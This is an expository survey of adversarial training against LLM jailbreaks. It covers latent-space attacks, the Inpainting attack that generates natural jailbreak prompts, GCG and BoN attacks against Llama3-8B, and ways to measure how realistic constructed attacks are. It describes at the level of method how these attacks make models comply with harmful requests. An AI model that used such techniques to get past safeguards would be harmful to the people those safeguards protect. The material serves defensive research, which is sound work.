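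Chen and colleagues argue that earlier latent attacks are too narrow. A targeted attack pushes a model towards one prepared answer, while real jailbreaks can make it role-play, write code or switch languages. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted training lowered harmfulness under an attack that disguises requests with code only from 23.3 to 19.9.

The target-free method searches for many changes at once. It records each change's average effect on a deeper layer as a column of a matrix, then maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is larger when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical. Training against these changes lowered harmfulness to 6.3 for the code attack.

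The researchers also found that training on 64 dissimilar changes worked as well as training on all 512, and they conclude that variety matters more than the number of changes. But they compared the 64 with a single targeted change and with no changes, not with 64 similar changes, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

Latent training can also move a weakness instead of removing it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that it concentrated Llama-2-7B's representation of refusal. This made the model somewhat more robust to attacks derived from other models but weaker against attacks derived from its own internals. The second kind of attack requires access to those internals, so how much this matters again depends on the threat model.

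### Natural attacks that latent training misses

A model can withstand attacks on its activations and still fail on a well-written prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes an attack called Inpainting, which generates such prompts with a diffusion language model, a type of model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The diffusion model is given a harmful reply and writes prompts that might have led to that reply.

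They compared it with two attacks that produce stranger text. GCG searches for a string of characters that works on a particular model, and BoN makes random changes to a prompt, such as scrambling letters, until one version works. The table shows how many of 100 harmful goals each attack achieved against Llama3-8B. "Any attack" also includes two other methods.

| Training | GCG | BoN | Inpainting | Any attack | Safe XSTest requests answered |
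|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0% |
| Latent attacks | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4% |
| Attacks on word representations | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4% |
| Natural prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6% |
| Natural prompts and attacks on word representations | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4% |

Each view explains part of this table. Training only on attacks against word representations left the model open to attacks in ordinary language, while training only on natural prompts left it open to scrambled text. Training on both protected the model much better than either one alone, and it answered as many safe requests as it did after training on word representations alone. Filtering out everything unnatural would have produced the model in the fourth row, where 88 of the 100 goals were achieved by at least one attack.

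The advantage on Inpainting is probably exaggerated, because the models in the last two rows had trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that wrote the test attacks, although for different harmful goals. Testing a defender against its self-play partner has a similar problem.

Hu and colleagues argue that the naturalness of the prompts is essential. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful goal, then trained one model on the 16 most likely to draw out the harmful response and another on the 16 least likely to. At equal helpfulness, the first model resisted 78% of Inpainting attacks and the second resisted 39%. This shows that successful attacks are better training data than failed ones, which would be true whether or not naturalness matters. A test of naturalness would have to compare natural and unnatural prompts that succeed equally often.

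### Training a classifier to spot constructed cases

Filtering for realism requires a way to measure it. One way is to collect equal numbers of real and constructed cases, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new samples. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference. An accuracy of a means the total variation distance between the two sources, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least 2a − 1. At 80% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.6.

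Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds M, and generated prompts for a given harmful reply differ from real ones by an average of at most ε, measured with the same distance, then the average loss on the two differs by at most 2Mε. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. But applying this result requires an upper limit on the distance, and a classifier provides only a lower one. A classifier can prove that a generator is unrealistic but not that it is realistic enough, because an accuracy of 50% may just mean that the classifier was too weak to detect the difference.

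A classifier's high accuracy can also mislead. If a generator ends every prompt with a full stop and users often don't, the classifier could tell their prompts apart by punctuation alone, and a developer who deleted the cases it flagged would lose good ones.

A classifier trained to distinguish constructed cases from real traffic can flag realistic attacks simply because they are rare in real traffic. Suppose a certain attack makes up 5% of the constructed cases and 0.01% of real traffic. In a sample with equal numbers of constructed and real cases, each example of the attack is 500 times as likely to be constructed as real, so a good classifier will assign it a 99.8% probability of being constructed. It will do so even if the developer copied the attack word for word from a real criminal's prompt. A filter that used this score would delete every copy of the attack, when the only problem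 is that there are too many. Comparing constructed attacks only with real attacks would avoid this, if the developer has enough real ones.

### Asking people

People can judge realism without a large sample of real attacks. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) had crowd workers rate whether examples were coherent, well-formed and likely to be human-written. Their method finds the words that most influence a classifier's decision, then has a small language model write new text around those words, aiming for the opposite label. They compared two versions of this method against TextFooler and HotFlip, which swap words in existing sentences.

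The table shows the results for hate-speech detection. The last column is the classifier's score on HateCheck, a separate test, after training on 150 examples from each method. The score was 55.01 before that training.

| Method | Judged natural | Fooled the classifier | HateCheck score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 55.59 |
| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55.92 |
| NaturalAdversaries, without access to the model's parameters | 67% | 30% | 55.90 |
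| NaturalAdversaries, with access | 73% | 21% | 56.69 |

The most natural examples fooled the classifier least often and helped it most. But HotFlip's examples, which people rated natural least often, helped as much as examples with a naturalness rating of 67%. In a second experiment, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, training on any of the four sets changed the score by less than 0.2 points. These results don't show that strange examples are useless for training. An older survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), similarly describes examples with invalid words or bad syntax as acceptable for making a model more robust, though weak as attacks on real systems because people and grammar checkers can easily spot the errors.

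Agreement among Gabriel and colleagues' workers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters also judge one case at a time, so they may find a question about being invisible natural without being able to tell that most of the set uses the same idea. A fluent case can also have the wrong label, which a rater asked only about style may not notice.

### Asking a model, and checking for a solution

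A language model can rate far more cases than people can, but its answers depend heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 gave opposite verdicts on the same transcripts when the question changed. Some developers instead measure how predictable the text is to a model, but this penalises users who write in a rare dialect or make many typing errors, and it favours the smooth, generic prose that models write. A rating model can also catch only the flaws it recognises, and Bailey and colleagues had to tell their guide model which ones to look for.

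In a solvability check, an expert or a stronger model tries to solve each case or show that it has no solution. This would catch the impossible triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8, which a reader might accept as an ordinary school question, but not a chain of 14 easy multiplications, which is solvable but of little use. For the hardest problems, there may be no stronger model available, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the problem is impossible or just difficult. The equivalent check in safety training is whether the model's response was really a violation, and the judge deciding this can make the same errors as any critic.

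The reliability and security views both support deleting cases that fail this last kind of check. An impossible problem or a harmless reply labelled as harmful teaches the wrong lesson regardless of who might send it, so a developer can delete it without consulting a threat model. The two views differ on scrambled text that really does make a chatbot misbehave. A low naturalness score is a good reason to ask who could send such a prompt, and perhaps to keep fewer copies of it, but not to delete them all.
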